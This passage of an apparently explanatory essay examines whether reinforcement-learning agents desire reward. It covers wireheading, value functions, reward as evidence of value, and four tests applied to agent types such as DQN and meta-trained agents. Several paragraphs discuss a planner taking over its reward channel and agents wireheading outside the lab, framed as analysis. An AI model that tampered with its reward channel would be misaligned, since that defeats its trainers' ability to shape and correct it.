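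Tan then applies the theory to an actor-critic program that balances a pole on a moving cart. Tan counts the error in the critic's predictions as the right kind of learning signal and concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires.

In Tan's version, unlike in a standard actor-critic, the critic's estimates also feed into the choice of moves. This change could matter a good deal for Haas's theory, which depends on what assigns value. It matters less for Schroeder's theory, which defines desire by the learning signal. On that theory, a critic that only trains the actor could be part of what makes something a desire, and engineers could remove that part without changing the robot's behavior, which reverses the deletion argument.

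On a strict reading, the theory also oddly implies that a trash robot with frozen weights has no desires, because it produces no learning signal. Yet the robot collects trash exactly as it did the day before. Someone who accepts the theory could reply that the frozen robot acts from habit, or that it keeps the desire as long as it would produce the signal if training resumed. The second reply makes the robot's desires depend on whether a server in another building is ready to run, which is hard to accept.

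Even if we accept the theory, the system wants whatever sets off the learning signal, such as an upright pole or a wrapper in the can, rather than reward itself. To want reward, a system would have to represent reward as something in the world and learn from that representation. On this theory, the ordinary trash robot may not even want trash in the can. The person with the button notices the wrapper and causes the learning signal, so the robot's own representation of the wrapper plays no part in producing it. A robot that computed its reward from its own camera images would fit the theory better.

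Schroeder restricts his theory to things that people want for their own sake, so it leaves out most of what a value function rates, which is why Haas presents her theory as an improvement. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that equating values with either rewards or expected values gives an incomplete account of humans and other animals, because reward can also have a place elsewhere in their thinking. As the title suggests, what an agent counts as a possibility may matter too. For example, an honest person may never consider stealing a wallet, and so doesn't need to give stealing it a low rating.

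### Predicting reward without valuing it

Suppose a trash robot uses a table of action values that all start at 0. It has learned values of 0.7 and 0.9 for steps on the way to the can. It has never pressed the reward button, so the entry for pressing it is still 0, although a press would bring a reward of 100. Every entry in the table is a prediction of reward, yet the most rewarding action has the lowest value. The robot heads for the can because the steps that led to reward in the past have higher values.

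One forum post makes the same point about people. Its writer fully expects that stimulating a certain part of his brain with an electrode would feel extremely important while it lasted, but he has no urge to have the electrode put in. In his view, his world model predicts a lot of reward from the electrode, but his value function doesn't, and the brain doesn't force the two to agree. If he tried it, his value function would learn to predict that reward too, and he would become addicted. AI researchers call direct stimulation of the reward channel *wireheading*.

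A planner's response to such a disagreement depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose its world model has learned from manuals that a button press produces a reward of 100, while its value function rates the situation after a press at 0. If the planner adds up the rewards that its world model predicts, it will press the button. If it uses only the value function's rating of the resulting situation, it won't. Some planners, such as DeepMind's MuZero, learn both a prediction of the next reward and a value function, so knowing that an agent plans with learned predictions isn't enough to tell whether it would press the button.

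An agent that understands its own training could also come to want reward directly. When an unexpected reward arrives, the update may credit whatever the agent was thinking about, and if that was the reward signal, the agent comes to find the signal more desirable. Byrnes expects other things to get credit too, such as food and friendship for humans. He thinks nearly all people have a weak drive to wirehead that competes with everything else they care about, and that an AI might end up the same way.

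The main objection is that a value function is wrong if it rates the button at 0, and that training exists to correct such errors. If better algorithms bring better predictions, and a planner rates its plans with an almost perfect prediction of reward, the planner will almost certainly try to take over its reward channel. The writer who gives the electrode example accepts that this would follow, but denies that better algorithms must bring better predictions about everything.

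In his view, the "purpose" of a value function is only a mnemonic for how its weights change. He compares it with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. People say the second network's purpose is to avoid being fooled, but if it could never be fooled, the first network would get no useful gradient and stop learning. The engineers want good images, not a perfect classifier. Similarly, engineers who want a robot that collects trash may deliberately leave its value function wrong about the button.

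This reply shows that engineers needn't aim for a perfect value function, but not that they can keep one accurate about trash and wrong about buttons, especially in a large network where each update affects many situations. A commenter also worried that most research uses environments where the agent can't reach its reward channel, so an algorithm that looks harmless there might still wirehead in the real world. The writer accepted that wireheading is plausible, though not inevitable.

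### Where an animal's rewards come from

The trash robot gets its reward when a person presses a button, and a program that plays a video game receives the change in score through a dedicated input. An animal has only its senses, so it has to work out for itself how good the taste of an apple is. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the *reward paradox*.

One proposal is that animals and people represent where they are and where they want to be on several scales, such as hunger, thirst or financial security, and that reward is the reduction in the distance between the two. For example, an animal short of 4 units of water and 3 units of food is a straight-line distance of 5 from its desired state.

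| Condition | One unit of water | One unit of food |
|---|---|---|
| Short of 4 water and 3 food | +0.76 | +0.53 |
| Short of 4 water only | +1 | −0.12 |
| Short of nothing | −1 | −1 |

The same mouthful of water produces a different reward in each row. This difference is hard to notice when a thirsty monkey works for juice in a laboratory, because each sip brings the monkey closer to its goal and the session ends when it stops being thirsty. An agent built this way would value being fed and hydrated rather than reward, which would be a by-product of measuring its progress.

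de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, objects that this only moves the question. People aren't born wanting to prove a mathematical conjecture, so they must learn such goals, and learning needs a target of its own. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, examines two ways in which people might acquire new rewards, namely conditioned reinforcement and social learning. In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes rewarding after it has often come with a reward. This explains how the set of rewards can grow, but it still has to start from something that was already rewarding.

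The opposite view, that reward is just the inborn response to things like food and sex, is also problematic because it implies that love and science are only means of triggering that response, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button to trigger it.

### Reward as evidence of value

de Font-Reaulx's own proposal is that reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and increase. He compares this to eyesight. Light on the retina helps the brain judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the object and not about the retina. Similarly, a reward signal changes how much a person values something without being the thing they value. Someone who knows that a signal is artificial can discount it, as they would an optical illusion.

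This matters in practice if the agent can reason about where a signal came from. Suppose an agent thinks a new can is equally likely to be sound or broken. A green light comes on for 90% of sound cans and 10% of broken ones. When the light comes on, the agent's estimate of the probability that the can is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent then learns that someone had jammed the light on, and its estimate returns to 0.5 because the light carried no information.

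A TD learner that treats the light as a reward of 1 would raise its estimate from 0.5 to 0.55 at a learning rate of 0.1. Information that the light was jammed wouldn't reverse this change, because the update rule has no step for retracting an earlier reward. The estimate would fall only after further experience with the can.

De Font-Reaulx argues that the proposal is still reinforcement learning, since the standard setup is a special case of it, and that ordinary TD learning can still find the right values if the signal is correct on average about basic value. TD learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading. For example, if healthy eating had basic value but the signal responded to sugar, the agent would learn to value sweets.

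De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, which addresses another likely objection, that it sounds like a mysterious fact about what is really good. In his example, Kurt does everything for the sake of holiness, and we can explain what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

The reply about TD learning makes the view hard to apply to today's agents. A Q-learner makes exactly the same updates whether we describe its rewards as its target or as evidence about something else, so we can't tell from the updates which description is right. We could tell only with an agent that would ignore a reward it knew to be false, so the view fits a deep Q-network less well than it fits an agent that someone could build or train.

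### Four tests

These positions disagree partly because each fits some kinds of agent better than others. Four questions separate the kinds:

1. Does the system still compute a prediction of reward when it acts after training?
2. Does this prediction decide between the available options?
3. If reward stops coming from its usual causes, does the system's behavior follow the reward?
4. Does this happen without any change to the weights?

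For the third question, suppose someone starts rewarding the robot for putting glass bottles on a shelf instead of wrappers in the can. Training may continue in the third test but not in the fourth. The table also includes a planner of the kind Byrnes describes. Only the agent in the "meta-trained" row receives its past rewards as an input. Entries with an asterisk are inferred from how the algorithm works, and the others are based on experiments.

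| System | 1. Predicts reward when acting | 2. Prediction decides | 3. Follows reward during training | 4. Follows reward with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Not by design* | Not by design* | Yes, if it samples the new reward* | No* |
| Actor-critic, separate critic | Not in the actor by design* | No* | Yes, if it samples the new reward* | No* |
| Actor and critic in one network | Yes, if the value head remains* | Unknown, but choices can depend on features that both heads use | Yes, if it samples the new reward* | No* |
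| Deep Q-network | Yes* | Yes* | Yes, if it samples the new reward* | No* |
| DDPG | Not in the actor by design* | No, it only shaped the actor* | Yes, through the critic* | No* |
| Meta-trained agent | Possibly, since its memory can hold what a prediction would need | Unknown, since a simple counter could make the same choices* | Yes, on tasks like those in training* | Yes, on tasks like those in training |
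| Planner with a learned value function | Yes* | Yes* | Yes, if it samples the new reward* | Only if its model takes in the change* |

Every system in the table can pass the third test, including REINFORCE, which doesn't need to predict reward. While training continues, the training algorithm changes the policy to suit the new reward, so passing is weak evidence of what the policy values. The fourth test removes the effect of these updates.

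The deep Q-network has the numbers that look most like desires, but with frozen weights it would keep collecting wrappers after they stopped earning reward. The meta-trained agent can switch to bottles without any change to its weights, though it may do so without predicting reward. Neither the tool view nor the desire view describes both agents well. The tool view fits the separate critic best, and the view that prediction isn't valuing fits the Q-network.

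As with the moved reward in the corridors, failing the fourth test means little if the system couldn't find out about the change. Passing all four tests wouldn't settle whether an agent values reward itself, because it might follow reward as a means to something else, such as being deployed, or as evidence about which objects its owner wants moved. Telling these possibilities apart takes further tests, such as the honest test or the one with the false display.

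A language model trained with GRPO belongs in the same row as REINFORCE as long as its prompt doesn't include its scores. If the prompt does include them, the model is more like the meta-trained agent, and researchers can run the fourth test by changing which answers score well. Kwon and colleagues ran a test of this kind by reversing the scores, which had only a small effect.
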